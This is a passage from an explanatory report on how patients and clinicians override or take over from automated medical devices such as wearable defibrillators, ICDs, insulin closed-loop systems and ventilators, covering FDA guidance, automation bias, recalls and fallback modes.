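| Study | Wearers | Appropriate shocks | Inappropriate shocks | Stopped by the wearer |
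|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olgin and colleagues (VEST) | 1,524 | 20 people (1.3%) | 9 people (0.6%) | Shocks in 69 people |
| *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* | 781 | 10 people (1.3%) | 2 people (0.3%) | Shocks in 22 people, over 47 episodes |
| Kovacs and colleagues | 456 | 17 episodes | None | Shocks in 89 episodes of sustained ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation |
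| Dang and colleagues | 134 | 3 people (2.2%) | None | 1,842 false alarms |
| Duncker and colleagues | 19,598 | 252 people (1.3%) | 105 people (0.5%) | No count |

Wearers used the veto during many real arrhythmias, not only against false detections. In the European registry, 24 of the 47 episodes in which wearers withheld a shock were sustained ventricular tachycardia. In the Swiss registry that Kovacs and colleagues analysed, 106 sustained episodes ended either in a shock or with the wearer preventing one, and wearers prevented it in 84% of them. The software had identified the rhythm correctly, but it couldn't determine from the heartbeat alone whether the person was still awake.

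It is harder to say whether those vetoes were good medical decisions. A shock hurts a conscious person, and the rhythm may stop by itself or respond to drugs in hospital, but it may also get worse. In VEST, three of the 69 people who had stopped a shock received an appropriate one within a few minutes and still died, and a fourth died 12 hours after an appropriate shock. The shock they stopped might have saved them, or they might have been too ill for any shock to help. Kovacs and colleagues note that no randomized trial has examined the outlook for people who tolerate ventricular tachycardia well enough to hold the buttons.

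Using the veto also takes a good deal of the wearer's attention. VEST participants received 57,451 arrhythmia alarms, about one for every 31 hours of wear, and nearly one in ten participants had more than 100. Most alarms were short, with a median of seven seconds. In the Swiss registry, 91% of the recordings that lasted at least 30 seconds were artefacts, for example from electrodes moving against the skin. The Berlin patients ended 61% of their false alarms by hand and pressed the button 1.9 times per alarm on average. Dang and colleagues add that repeated pressing often raised the heart rate through stress, which is a problem because the device checks for fast heart rates.

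Some people respond to alarms by taking the vest off. One Berlin patient stopped wearing it because of frequent artefact alarms and then had a sudden cardiac death. Across the Swiss registry, though, people with three or more alarms a month wore the vest as long each day as everyone else, about 20.8 hours. Alarms therefore don't seem to make most people stop wearing it, but an average can hide the few who do.

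Inappropriate shocks happen despite the buttons. In the German study, 150 of 545 treatments (28%) were inappropriate, a rate of about 0.35 per 100 patient-months. Rates for two newer devices are of the same order. The American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Defibrillator for Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2024) gives 0.36 per 100 patient-months for an adhesive patch, based on only 11 shocks. Kestra's *Largest Real World Study of Wearable Defibrillators Confirms Strong Effectiveness and Safety* (2025) gives the equivalent of 0.65 for its ASSURE device, in a registry of 21,612 people. Some of the wearers who received inappropriate shocks were presumably asleep, confused or too slow to reach the buttons.

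### Why the wearer of an ICD has no veto

An ICD treats the same rhythms from inside the body, but it gives no series of warnings before a shock, so the person has no chance to refuse it. Designers could in principle add a warning and a handheld button for refusing the shock, but waiting for a response would delay treatment for everyone who was already unconscious.

The implant also has less need of a veto because it usually gets a cleaner signal. *Inappropriate shock with subcutaneous ICD versus transvenous ICD* (McIntyre, 2025) reports on a pooled analysis of two randomized trials with 1,342 patients. The rate of first inappropriate shocks was 1.5% a year for patients whose ICD had a lead running through a vein into the heart, and 2.5% a year for those with a subcutaneous ICD, whose lead lies under the skin outside the rib cage. The German figures for the wearable device correspond to roughly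 3% a year, even though its wearers could stop shocks. The patients and time periods differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the devices, but it fits Kovacs and colleagues' view that the buttons are a second safeguard for a sensor of limited reliability.

The two kinds of implant give inappropriate shocks for different reasons. With a lead in the heart, 32 of 36 first inappropriate shocks occurred because the device mistook a fast rhythm in the upper chambers for a dangerous one in the lower chambers. With a subcutaneous lead, 29 of 57 came from misreading other parts of the heartbeat signal and 16 from electrical interference or muscle activity. A filter designed to reduce this misreading showed no clear benefit, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful reduction.

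#### How clinicians overrule an ICD in advance

Clinicians have the authority that the wearer lacks, but they mostly use it months before any shock, when they program how fast a rhythm must be and how long it must last before the ICD treats it. If a heart races at 185 beats a minute for 20 seconds and then returns to normal, an ICD set to wait 2.5 seconds will begin treatment, but one set to wait a minute will not.

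MADIT-RIT, a trial that Moss and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, tested this choice in 1,500 people. Conventional programming began treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute and after one second at 200 or more. The delayed program began treatment after 60 seconds at the lower range, 12 seconds at 200 to 249 and 2.5 seconds at 250 or more. A third program did not treat rates below 200.

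Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of the conventional group received an inappropriate treatment, compared with 5% of the delayed group and 4% of the group with the higher threshold. In the conventional group 6.6% of patients died, compared with 4.3% in the delayed group and 3.2% in the higher-threshold group. The reduction in deaths relative to conventional programming was statistically significant for the higher threshold and fell just short of significance for the longer delay. Most of the treatments avoided were bursts of rapid pacing, which many patients barely feel, so painful shocks fell much less than inappropriate treatments overall.

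The trial still changed which settings count as cautious. The group treated fastest did no better and probably did worse, although fast treatment had seemed safer because a missed rhythm can kill. In a 2015 consensus statement, heart rhythm societies recommended longer detection times and higher thresholds. A longer detection time works somewhat like a clinician's advance veto on treating any rhythm that stops within that time.

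#### What a magnet does

When an ICD keeps giving needless shocks, staff can hold a magnet over it. Most models then stop responding to fast rhythms but continue to pace the heart if it beats too slowly, and they return to normal when the magnet is removed. Surgical teams use the same method to keep electrical instruments from triggering a shock. Staff need an external defibrillator within reach because the magnet also blocks necessary shocks. A clinician needs a programming device to change the ICD's settings or to switch shocks off permanently, as some patients choose near death.

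A patient could also hold a magnet over the device, but would rarely know when to. The magnet helps after a first needless shock, when the patient has good reason to expect another, but only if someone can establish that the heart rhythm is harmless, which is hard to do at home.

### When the patient chose the moment of the shock

One group of implants gave the patient much more say. In the late 1990s, InControl's Metrix delivered shocks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. Atrial fibrillation causes symptoms and raises the risk of stroke, but it seldom kills within minutes, so the shock did not have to be immediate.

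Wellens, Lau and colleagues reported in *Circulation* in 1998 that the device ended 96% of 227 episodes in 41 patients. In 27% of episodes, the abnormal rhythm soon returned and the patient needed more than one shock. Those early treatments took place under medical observation, but in later studies patients could start the treatment themselves at home. A patient could then finish a meeting, sit down, take a sedative if a doctor had prescribed one, and trigger the shock.

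Medtronic's Jewel AF implant treated both the upper and lower chambers of the heart. Doctors could set it so that the patient triggered atrial shocks with a handheld activator, while the implant treated dangerous ventricular rhythms on its own. The patient then had full authority over atrial shocks but none over ventricular ones, because atrial rhythms could safely go untreated for longer.

Stand-alone atrial defibrillators fell out of use. The usual explanations are that the shocks hurt and that doctors increasingly treated atrial fibrillation with catheters that destroy small areas of heart tissue. Being able to choose when the shock came made the treatment more bearable, but apparently not enough for many people to want it repeatedly.

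### When insulin users think the controller is wrong

Disagreements about insulin are slower and much more common. For example, an infection, premenstrual insulin resistance or a high-fat meal may raise a person's need for insulin above the controller's limits. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which users wanted to work with the controller and give it information when it wasn't "aggressive" enough. In such cases, the user often knows something that the glucose sensor can't measure.

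#### Extra doses

The direct response is a manual dose, which risks correcting the same high twice. In the earlier example, with glucose at 220 mg/dL and 1.2 units of insulin still active, the calculator suggests 1.0 unit. An impatient user who ignores the active insulin overrides this and takes the full 2.2 units. That brings the active insulin to 3.4 units. At 50 mg/dL per unit, this is enough to lower glucose by 170 mg/dL, to 50 mg/dL.

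The controller can reduce the effect of this mistake by withholding background insulin. At a background rate of 1 unit an hour, however, withholding the extra 1.2 units takes 72 minutes, and the effect on glucose comes later still. ADCES advises users of Tandem, Omnipod 5 and twiist pumps that it is best not to override the suggested dose, but allows exceptions. These exceptions matter because a user who knows that a second helping of pasta is about to raise their glucose can predict the rise better than the pump can.

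#### Invented carbohydrates

Some users get more insulin by announcing food they haven't eaten. ADCES warns MiniMed 780G users not to enter these "fake carbs", because they raise the risk of low glucose and make glucose more variable. It gives iLet users a similar warning about announcing meals to correct high glucose. These are the two systems in the comparison that don't let users choose the size of a dose, so some users evidently overrule the controller this way instead.

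Entering a false meal is worse than giving a manual dose of the same size because it also gives the controller false information. If someone's carbohydrate ratio is 10 grams per unit, entering 20 grams they won't eat produces about 2 units of insulin. A controller that uses carbohydrate entries in its forecast will predict a rise in glucose from that food, so it may be slow to cut background insulin as glucose falls. On the iLet, a false dinner can also alter later doses for real dinners. The software's 200 mg/dL cutoff for learning prevents some of this, but not when someone announces a false meal at 190. A clinician reviewing the records may be misled by the false entries and adjust the carbohydrate ratio to fit them.

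ADCES gives no figure for how often people enter food they don't eat. This would be difficult to measure because the pump's log shows these entries the same way as real meals. Researchers would have to compare the entries with food diaries or ask users directly, and users who know the official advice may not admit to ignoring it.

#### A way to push the controller without replacing it

CamAPS FX, an insulin app developed in Cambridge, has a built-in mode called "Boost" for users who want more insulin. It raises automatic insulin delivery by about 35% for a period the user chooses, while the controller still responds to every glucose reading. Boost turns off once glucose reaches the target, even if time remains. Another mode, "Ease off", raises the glucose target, reduces insulin delivery, and stops it altogether if glucose drops below 126 mg/dL.

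Ware and colleagues analysed eight weeks of past data from four trials. Of the 143 participants, aged 1 to 80, they included the 76 who had used Boost on at least ten days. These people, or their parents, turned it on for at least half an hour on 45% of the days analysed, typically for 103 minutes in total. Many users therefore disagreed with even a good controller several times a week.

Despite the extra insulin, users didn't spend more time with low glucose on days when they used Boost. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.18% of the time on those days, compared with 3.28% on other days. It was above 300 mg/dL for more of the time (2.37% versus 0.98%), most likely because they used Boost when their glucose was already high.

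The results support the claim of "safety" in the study's title for people who choose when to use Boost. They can't show that Boost lowers glucose faster than the ordinary controller would have. The researchers also compared calendar days, so a low at 1 a.m. after a late-evening Boost would count towards the following day. A randomized comparison of Boost with manual corrections would be more useful, because users choose between those two. Boost is still the better design in principle, because the user supplies the missing information ("I need more than usual") and the controller keeps checking whether it remains true.

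#### Leaving automatic mode

Users can turn a controller off and go back to running the pump themselves. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop system on the US market, went on sale there in 2017. Many early users turned its controller off because supervising it took too much work.

Messer and colleagues reported in *Pediatric Diabetes* in 2020 that 30% of 92 young people had stopped using the automatic mode within six months. Those who began with a higher HbA1c, and so had the most to gain, were more likely to stop. Among young users at the same centre, Berget and colleagues found that time in automatic mode fell from about 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth. Lal and colleagues followed another group for a year and reported in *Diabetes Care* in 2019 that about a third of those who started automatic mode had given it up, most often because of problems with the sensor.

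Few of these people seem to have stopped using the system because of a particular dose. They complained about fingerstick tests to calibrate the sensor, alarms, and the time the system took. The controller could return a decision to the user at inconvenient moments, and the user could stop these requests only by turning it off.

These figures are out of date and are little guide to how many people abandon current systems. In the trials that Ware and colleagues analysed, participants spent a median of 99% of their time in closed loop. That median is inflated because trial volunteers are motivated and the researchers excluded days with less than 70% closed-loop use, but the gap between 51% and 99% is too large for those reasons to explain fully.

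### When someone arrives in hospital with their own insulin system

At home, people can usually use their insulin pumps as they like. In hospital, staff become responsible for the patient's insulin, but the patient may be the only person there who knows how to work the device. The American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Care in Diabetes* for 2026 favour continued use of personal pumps and automated systems when this is clinically appropriate, the person can manage the device safely, and the hospital has trained staff and a protocol. Staff also confirm glucose with blood tests when they make dosing decisions, rather than relying only on the sensor that guides the controller at home.

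In practice, patients in hospital can manage their own insulin pumps only while the clinical team judges that the conditions for doing so are met. The patient chooses boluses, changes infusion sets and tells the nurses what the pump has delivered. Common reasons for switching to injections or an insulin drip include ketoacidosis, critical illness, a risk of self-harm and a lack of pump supplies. Patients usually also have to take the pump off temporarily for an MRI scan.

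Removing an insulin pump overrules it, but staff then have to provide insulin another way. Pumps use rapid-acting insulin, so a person with type 1 diabetes has almost no insulin left a few hours after disconnection and can develop ketoacidosis. Staff have to give long-acting insulin early enough to take effect. They can read the person's usual doses from most pumps. Even the iLet, which has no programmed basal rates, displays total, basal and meal insulin. ADCES says these figures can help with working out injection doses.

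A patient who loses capacity (the ability to understand and make the decision at hand) no longer meets the main condition for self-management. The controller may keep adjusting basal insulin well while its user is delirious, but nobody is announcing meals, noticing a dislodged tube or answering alarms. The clinical team usually takes over, using insulin that its own staff can control. A parent or experienced carer can sometimes run the pump instead, if the hospital agrees and they can be there reliably. Knowing how to use the device doesn't by itself give a relative the legal authority to decide on treatment.

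A patient can also lose and regain capacity within an hour. Someone with a glucose of 45 mg/dL may be confused and insist on an insulin bolus for the meal in front of them. Staff would be right to suspend the pump and treat the low glucose first, then return the controls once the patient can think clearly again. The decision is harder when the patient is thinking clearly and the doctor still wants the pump off. An adult with capacity can generally refuse its removal but can't oblige the hospital to supervise a device that its staff don't know how to use, so much depends on whether anyone on duty has the training to make continued use safe.

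## What happens when the controller stops or hands control back?

People who overrule a controller choose when to take over, but when a device detects a fault and can't go on, the person who has to take over may be asleep, driving or busy with another patient. The device enters what engineers call its fallback mode. Whoever takes over has to work out what went wrong and what the device has already done to the body, usually while treatment is off or running without adjustment.

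### A handover, step by step

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives an example of a good handover, in which a sensor disconnects while the device is adjusting a drug automatically.

1. The device detects that it has lost the sensor.
2. It enters a fallback mode. Here it keeps giving the drug at a preset rate, which no longer responds to the patient.
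3. It alerts the user.
4. It shows the user how much drug it gave in automatic mode, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem.
5. The user reconnects the sensor or treats the patient by hand. Before automatic control resumes, the device asks what treatment the user gave in the meantime.

The question in the last step protects the dose limits. Suppose a device may give at most 50 mg of a drug and has given 45 mg when the sensor fails. A nurse then gives 10 mg by hand. The patient has had 55 mg, but the device has counted only 45 mg and would allow another 5 mg.

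A handover that depends on a person works only if everything happens in time:

time to detect + time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Suppose an insulin pump stops at 2 a.m. with glucose at 120 mg/dL, and glucose then rises by 1 mg/dL a minute. If the pump detects the fault in 10 minutes, the user wakes 40 minutes later and replacing the tubing takes 15, glucose reaches about 185. If the user sleeps until 7 a.m., glucose reaches 420, and ketones may be building up by then. Some people with a pacemaker have almost no heartbeat of their own and may faint within seconds if pacing stops. An alarm can't bring help in time, so the pacemaker's fallback mode has to keep them safe on its own.

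### Stop, carry on, or return to manual settings

Most fallback modes do one of three things.

| Fallback | Example | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop treatment | An insulin pump that detects a blocked tube | Too much treatment is dangerous and the body can manage without it for a while | Nobody responds before the body needs more |
| Continue at a fixed rate | A pacemaker that can't read the heartbeat through interference | A gap in treatment could kill quickly | The rate may not suit what the body needs |
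| Return to manual settings | A Tandem insulin pump with its controller turned off | Someone has kept the settings up to date | The settings may be wrong by the time the device uses them |

A short stop in insulin delivery is usually safer than an unwanted dose, but a stop that is harmless for half an hour can lead to ketoacidosis if it continues overnight.

If the pump works and only the controller has failed, manual settings are usually better than no insulin. In one recall of Tandem pumps (85 units, according to the FDA record), users were instructed to turn off the Control-IQ+ controller immediately. They could keep using the pump, which would deliver insulin at their programmed rates without automatic adjustments.

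Returning to the programmed rates only works if they are still right. A bad rate may show up in everyday use on a Tandem pump, but the Omnipod 5 ignores those rates in normal automatic delivery, so they can become outdated without anyone noticing. Its software partly guards against this by using the lower of the programmed rate and its own estimate when sensor readings are missing. This protects against too much insulin better than against too little. The iLet has no programmed rates to return to.

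A pacemaker normally monitors the heart and sends a pulse when a natural beat doesn't come. Many pacemakers switch to pacing at a fixed rate if electrical interference prevents them from detecting heartbeats. Some of those pulses will be unnecessary, and a badly timed one can occasionally trigger a dangerous rhythm. For someone who depends on pacing, that is still a much smaller risk than having no pulses.

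A pacemaker's backup mode can also fail. In December 2024, Boston Scientific warned doctors that some of its ACCOLADE pacemakers could enter "Safety Mode", a permanent backup state with fixed settings. In this mode the pacemaker still senses heartbeats, but its electrode arrangement can also pick up signals from the chest muscles. It can count those signals as heartbeats and withhold pacing, which a patient who depends on the pacemaker can't tolerate. Doctors couldn't reprogram a device in Safety Mode and had to replace it.

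### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's September 2023 guidance covers closed-loop devices such as anaesthesia machines, ventilators and insulin systems. Its recommendations aren't binding, and manufacturers can take another approach if it meets the law.

The FDA recommends entrance criteria so that automatic control begins only when the controller has enough information about the patient. When an automatic mode ends, the device should give the user enough information about the patient and itself to take over safely.

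Manufacturers should consider upper and lower limits on how much treatment the device delivers, how fast that amount can change, and the total over time. The total should include treatment the body hasn't responded to yet (for insulin, this is called insulin on board). In the agency's example, a machine that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never let oxygen fall below 21%, roughly its level in air.

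The fallback mode should not impede the user from safely taking over. Designers should consider how quickly users react, what training they need and whether they can reach the necessary controls. For example, a fallback that requires a passcode known only to the day staff would prevent the night staff from taking over. The FDA also wants manufacturers to verify that users can do what the fallback requires of them.

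A device should warn users when it is approaching its limits as well as when it has failed. For example, a pump should give a warning when it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. This gives the user time to prepare before the controller stops or hands back control.

The device should record its variables, every change of mode, what users entered and how often clinicians intervened. If someone is injured, investigators can then use the record to work out what happened, which also matters for deciding who is liable.

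The FDA's most demanding recommendation applies to devices whose instructions rely on the user to recognize a danger and intervene. The manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Writing "monitor the patient closely" in the manual isn't enough. The agency also recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults and fallback modes, because some mistakes appear only in realistic use.

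The guidance leaves the hardest choices to manufacturers, including the maximum handover time and the right fallback for each kind of device. This is reasonable for a document that covers both insulin and anaesthesia, but much then depends on how well each company justifies its choices and how closely the agency checks them.

The FDA guidance also gives little detail on learned controllers, although most current devices use conventional control software. The FDA says the guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it advises companies to discuss such designs with the agency. The guidance does ask companies to describe the model, how they trained it, and whether the training and test data represent the intended patients. But it doesn't explain how a learned controller should detect that a patient is unlike those in its training data, or when it should hand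 over control.

Parts of the FDA's guidance may apply to implants such as pacemakers and nerve stimulators, but the agency notes that these devices can raise further issues, including long-term use, that the guidance doesn't cover. Manufacturers may need separate guidance for these implants, and some of the patients who use them have the least time to respond if the controller stops or hands back control.

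### How supervision gets worse

A reliable controller gives people little to do, which can make them worse at stepping in when it fails. The FDA names four hazards of this kind:

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to trust information from an automated system without checking it. A pump user might accept a suggested dose although the glucose reading doesn't match how they feel.
- **Complacency** means monitoring the device less often or less carefully because it seems unlikely to be wrong. A nurse might stop checking a ventilator that has worked well all week.
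- **Loss of situational awareness** means knowing less about the state of the patient or the device because the device makes and carries out the decisions. A doctor called to an alarm may not know that the drug dose has doubled since noon.
- **Skill degradation** is the loss of the ability to make and carry out decisions that the device normally handles. Someone who has used an automated pump for years may no longer know how to work out an injection.

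Unlike complacency, automation bias can lead a person who is paying full attention to the screen to believe a wrong number. Checking the same screen more often won't fix this, but an independent measurement might, such as a fingerstick test when a sensor reading seems odd.

Goddard and colleagues estimated the effect of automation bias in a 2012 review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. When a computer system gave clinicians wrong advice, their risk of making a wrong decision rose by about 26%. Those systems gave advice and left clinicians to act. A closed-loop device has already acted, so a user has to notice its decision before disagreeing with it.

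The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias and failed alarms during practice. A nurse probably learns more from missing a simulated failure than from a lecture on complacency.

#### When good control hides a worsening patient

The FDA also warns that automatic correction can hide deterioration. Suppose a ventilator adjusts oxygen to keep a patient's blood oxygen saturation at 94%, with an alarm set at 90%. As the lungs get worse, the ventilator raises the oxygen it delivers from 30% to 50%, then 80%. Saturation stays at 94%, so the alarm doesn't sound. Without the controller, saturation would have fallen or a nurse would have had to turn up the oxygen, and someone would have noticed the deterioration hours earlier.

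When the ventilator reaches 100% oxygen, staff take over a much sicker patient whose oxygen cannot be raised any further. The FDA's remedy is to display current and past treatment levels, with an alarm on those levels where necessary. In closed-loop control, staff can learn more from the amount of treatment needed to keep a reading normal than from the reading itself.

### The Tandem Mobi recall

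The Tandem Mobi, a small insulin pump, stops delivery when it detects a blockage. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall because some pumps could detect blockages that weren't there. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report of the agency's announcement.

The failure began at the first step of the handover, when the pump raised a blockage alarm and suspended insulin although nothing obstructed the flow. Insulin stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. If the user responded slowly or the false alarms continued, glucose could rise enough to require hospital treatment.

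Stopping makes sense when the blockage is real, because if the pump kept pushing, pressure could build up behind the blockage and release several doses at once when it cleared. The user may also have to replace the tubing, which the pump can't do. But when the alarm is false, all the danger comes from waiting for someone to respond. A pump could in principle test the line again after a few minutes and resume if insulin flowed, though that would help only if the second test was more reliable than the first.

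Repeated false alarms also lead users to dismiss real ones. Someone who has cleared five false blockage alarms by pressing "resume" will probably press it again at the next alarm, even if the tube really is blocked.

The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class. Tandem told customers to stop using the identified pumps and sent updated instructions to all other Mobi users. The injury count doesn't show the risk per user because the news report omits how many people used the affected pumps. An injury reported in association with a fault also wasn't necessarily caused by it. Still, more than a thousand reports suggest that having to respond to a fault is more than a minor inconvenience for users.

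#### When a broken alarm stops the pump

An earlier fault in the Mobi insulin pump involved the small motor that vibrates to alert the user. The pump's software checks the current through this motor. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care Issues Correction for Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2025), the software could wrongly detect a motor failure. The pump then stopped insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app, so the user had to take over without the live glucose readings that the app normally showed.

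Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by 4 November 2025. The problem affected more than 17,700 devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*. A software update fixed the problem.

The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care Issues Correction for Certain t:slim X2 Insulin Pumps* describes a similar problem in another Tandem pump, in which faulty speaker wiring could stop insulin delivery. Tandem reported 700 confirmed adverse events and 59 injuries, with no deaths.

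A pump that can't alert its user is a concern because it can't hand over control safely if something else goes wrong. But stopping the insulin creates an immediate emergency to avoid a possible later one. The Mobi could also give audible alerts, so a better response to a suspected motor fault would have been to keep delivering insulin and sound an alert telling the user to arrange a replacement.

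### The Omnipod leaks

Two recalls in 2026 involved the Omnipod, a disposable insulin pump, called a Pod, that sticks to the skin. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) reports that certain Omnipod 5 Pods could have a small tear in their internal tubing, letting insulin leak inside the Pod. Some leaks triggered an alarm, but others went unnoticed. Insulet, the manufacturer, had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April.

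In the second recall, the tear was in the cannula, the short tube that carries insulin under the skin. A user might feel wetness or smell insulin, or might notice nothing, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice on these Pods. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May.

An undetected leak reduces the dose and gives the controller a false record of how much insulin the body has received. In the earlier example of a simplified controller, a glucose level of 250 mg/dL leads the pump to deliver (250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 units. If half of this leaks out, the body receives 1.4 units, but the controller records 2.8.

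| One hour later | What the controller calculates | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 230 mg/dL | 230 mg/dL |
| Insulin still active | 2.1 units | 1.05 units |
| Further insulin needed | 0.3 units | 1.35 units |

The controller therefore gives less than a quarter of the insulin the person needs, and half of that also leaks. Even a perfect glucose sensor wouldn't correct the error in the insulin record.

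The Omnipod 5 has an alert that may help. If glucose stays high despite repeated deliveries, the system can reach its limits and advise the user to troubleshoot. But according to an FDA (2026) record of the first recall, this alert responds to limits on automated delivery and doesn't detect the leak directly. It may therefore come late or not at all. The agency told users in its public notices not to rely only on alarms and to replace any Pod from an affected lot.

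The injury counts don't show whether a false alarm is worse than a missed fault. Insulet said the second recall covered about 7 million Pods, roughly 60% of which had already been used or had expired. There were about six reported serious injuries per million used or expired Pods. But only some Pods had a tear, and users who never noticed a leak may not have reported the high glucose that followed.

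Designers can't reduce both missed faults and unnecessary stops just by adjusting a fault detector's threshold, because a more sensitive detector finds more real faults but also stops more working pumps. A second source of information can reduce both. Persistently high glucose after large recorded doses suggests that insulin isn't arriving, and falling glucose suggests that it is. But glucose responds too slowly to show this within minutes, so a careful user can still help by looking at the tubing, feeling for wetness and testing for ketones.

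### How well do people take over?

When an insulin pump hands control back at night, its alarm may not wake the user. In a 2005 study in *Diabetes Technology & Therapeutics*, Buckingham and colleagues filmed 20 children and adolescents overnight. The participants woke to 29% of individual glucose alarms and 66% of alarm events, which could include several alarms. Current devices can be louder and can alert a parent's phone, so alarms probably get a response more often now. The results are still a good reason not to design a fallback that relies on a sleeping child responding to the first alarm.

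Hospital staff are awake, but they hear many alarms. In a 2017 paper in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Bonafide and colleagues analysed video of nurses at a children's hospital. Only 50 of 11,745 monitor alarms required action, and the typical response took about 10 minutes, but nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They evidently used what they knew about an alarm to decide how quickly to respond. This is sensible, but it can delay the response when a serious fault triggers an alarm that sounds routine.

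In studies of automated cars, people reacted much faster. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to take over. That average is a poor guide to medicine because the drivers were already in their seats and usually had to brake or steer. A nurse may have to walk to the room, silence the alarm, read the screen and work out what the device has been doing before making any change.

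Research on skill loss suggests that people lose the mental skills a task requires before the physical ones. In a 2014 study in *Human Factors*, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the automation. The equivalent for an insulin user would be still being able to give an injection but no longer knowing how many units to take.

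There is also some evidence of skill loss in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy at four Polish centres that had introduced machine-learning software for spotting polyps. They reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 that doctors working without the software found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The software also helps doctors interpret images, while most closed-loop devices run conventional control software and deliver treatment themselves. The result makes skill loss among clinicians plausible, but it doesn't show how much a ventilator or pump would cause.

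None of these studies measures a full handover from a medical controller to a person, and the recall notices report injuries but not how long users took to respond. If pumps record every suspension and restart, manufacturers could calculate and publish how long their users typically go without insulin after an alarm, by day and by night. That figure would be better evidence of whether a fallback is safe than a statement that users must respond promptly.

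### What trials of automated ventilation found

Trials of ventilators provide better evidence on what happens when a controller takes over routine adjustments. The systems in these trials use conventional control software, and staff supervise them at the bedside.

Automation reduces manual work. In a trial published in *Minerva Anestesiologica* in 2018, Arnal and colleagues randomly assigned 60 intensive care patients to an automated mode called INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation. Staff made a median of five manual changes per patient a day with the automated mode and ten with conventional ventilation.

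Manual adjustments fell far more in a crossover study of 32 premature infants that Claure and colleagues published in *Pediatrics* in 2011, from 112 a day to 10 under automatic oxygen control. The infants' oxygen saturation was in the intended range 47% of the time, compared with 40% under manual control. They spent less time above the range but more time below it, so the controller improved overall control and also shifted the balance of risk from too much oxygen towards too little.

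Evidence that computer-driven systems get patients off ventilators faster is mixed. In 2006, Lellouche and colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* that such a system cut the median time from five days to three in a study of 144 patients. Two years later, Rose and colleagues tested the same kind of system in 102 patients at an Australian hospital and found no such advantage over experienced nurses. The comparison groups probably explain the difference, because automation helps most where staff are too busy to adjust the ventilator as soon as the patient is ready.

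The results of the much larger ACTiVE trial, published in *JAMA* in 2025, fit this explanation. The trial compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with conventional ventilation under a protocol in about 1,200 adults. Both groups had a median of about 16 to 17 days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28 days, with no significant difference.

Hospitals can still have good reasons to use a controller that saves work without changing recovery. But a nurse who changes the oxygen 10 times a day may learn less about how an infant is responding than one who changes it 112 times, and counting adjustments doesn't measure this. A useful trial would stage a controller failure in a simulator after a long uneventful shift, then compare how quickly nurses who had used automatic control and nurses who had used manual control noticed the problem and chose the right settings.

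## Who is in charge when the system is spread over several devices and companies?

Working out what went wrong is easiest when one company built the whole device, but many insulin systems combine parts from several companies. A person in Britain might wear a glucose sensor from Abbott and a pump from the Swiss company Ypsomed. The controller, the CamAPS FX app, runs on an ordinary phone. The records go to Glooko, which stores diabetes data online for patients and clinics.

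A single dosing decision involves all of these parts:

1. The sensor measures glucose and sends the reading to the phone by Bluetooth.
2. The app calculates how much insulin to give.
3. The phone sends the command to the pump over a second Bluetooth link.
4. The pump delivers the insulin and confirms this to the phone.
5. The phone uploads the record over the internet.

The app sets the dose, but only the pump can work without the other. If the phone's battery dies, the pump soon returns to the basal rates that the user programmed. Losing the internet connection doesn't affect dosing, but a parent or clinic monitoring remotely stops receiving data.

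Other designs put the controller in the pump. The Omnipod 5 algorithm runs on the Pod, according to an FDA (2025) clearance letter, and Medtronic's SmartGuard is part of the pump's built-in software, according to a device description that Innolitics republished. In these systems the controller can keep adjusting insulin if the phone fails. But an Omnipod user who runs the pump from a phone could not request a meal dose until the phone worked again.

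Every system needs readings from the sensor. The ADCES comparison shows how differently five systems respond when the readings stop.

| System | What happens without sensor readings |
|---|---|
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | After 20 minutes, the pump returns to programmed basal rates |
| twiist | After more than 15 minutes without data, the pump returns to programmed basal rates within 30 minutes |
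| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, the Pod gives a basal rate that its software chose, without adjusting it to glucose |
| MiniMed 780G | The pump does much the same, but returns to programmed rates if the user doesn't enter a fingerstick reading in time |
| iLet | The pump keeps dosing from fingerstick readings for up to 72 hours, then can't deliver insulin until the sensor reconnects |

The iLet can continue automatic dosing for days without a sensor, but only if its user keeps testing their blood glucose. Someone travelling without spare sensors would need another source of insulin by the fourth day.

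A part that doesn't choose the dose can still stop treatment. In 2024 a version of Tandem's iPhone app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. Some pumps shut down earlier than their users expected, even though the controller was in the pump and its calculations were correct. The FDA had reported 224 injuries by mid-April.

### How US rules let companies combine insulin parts

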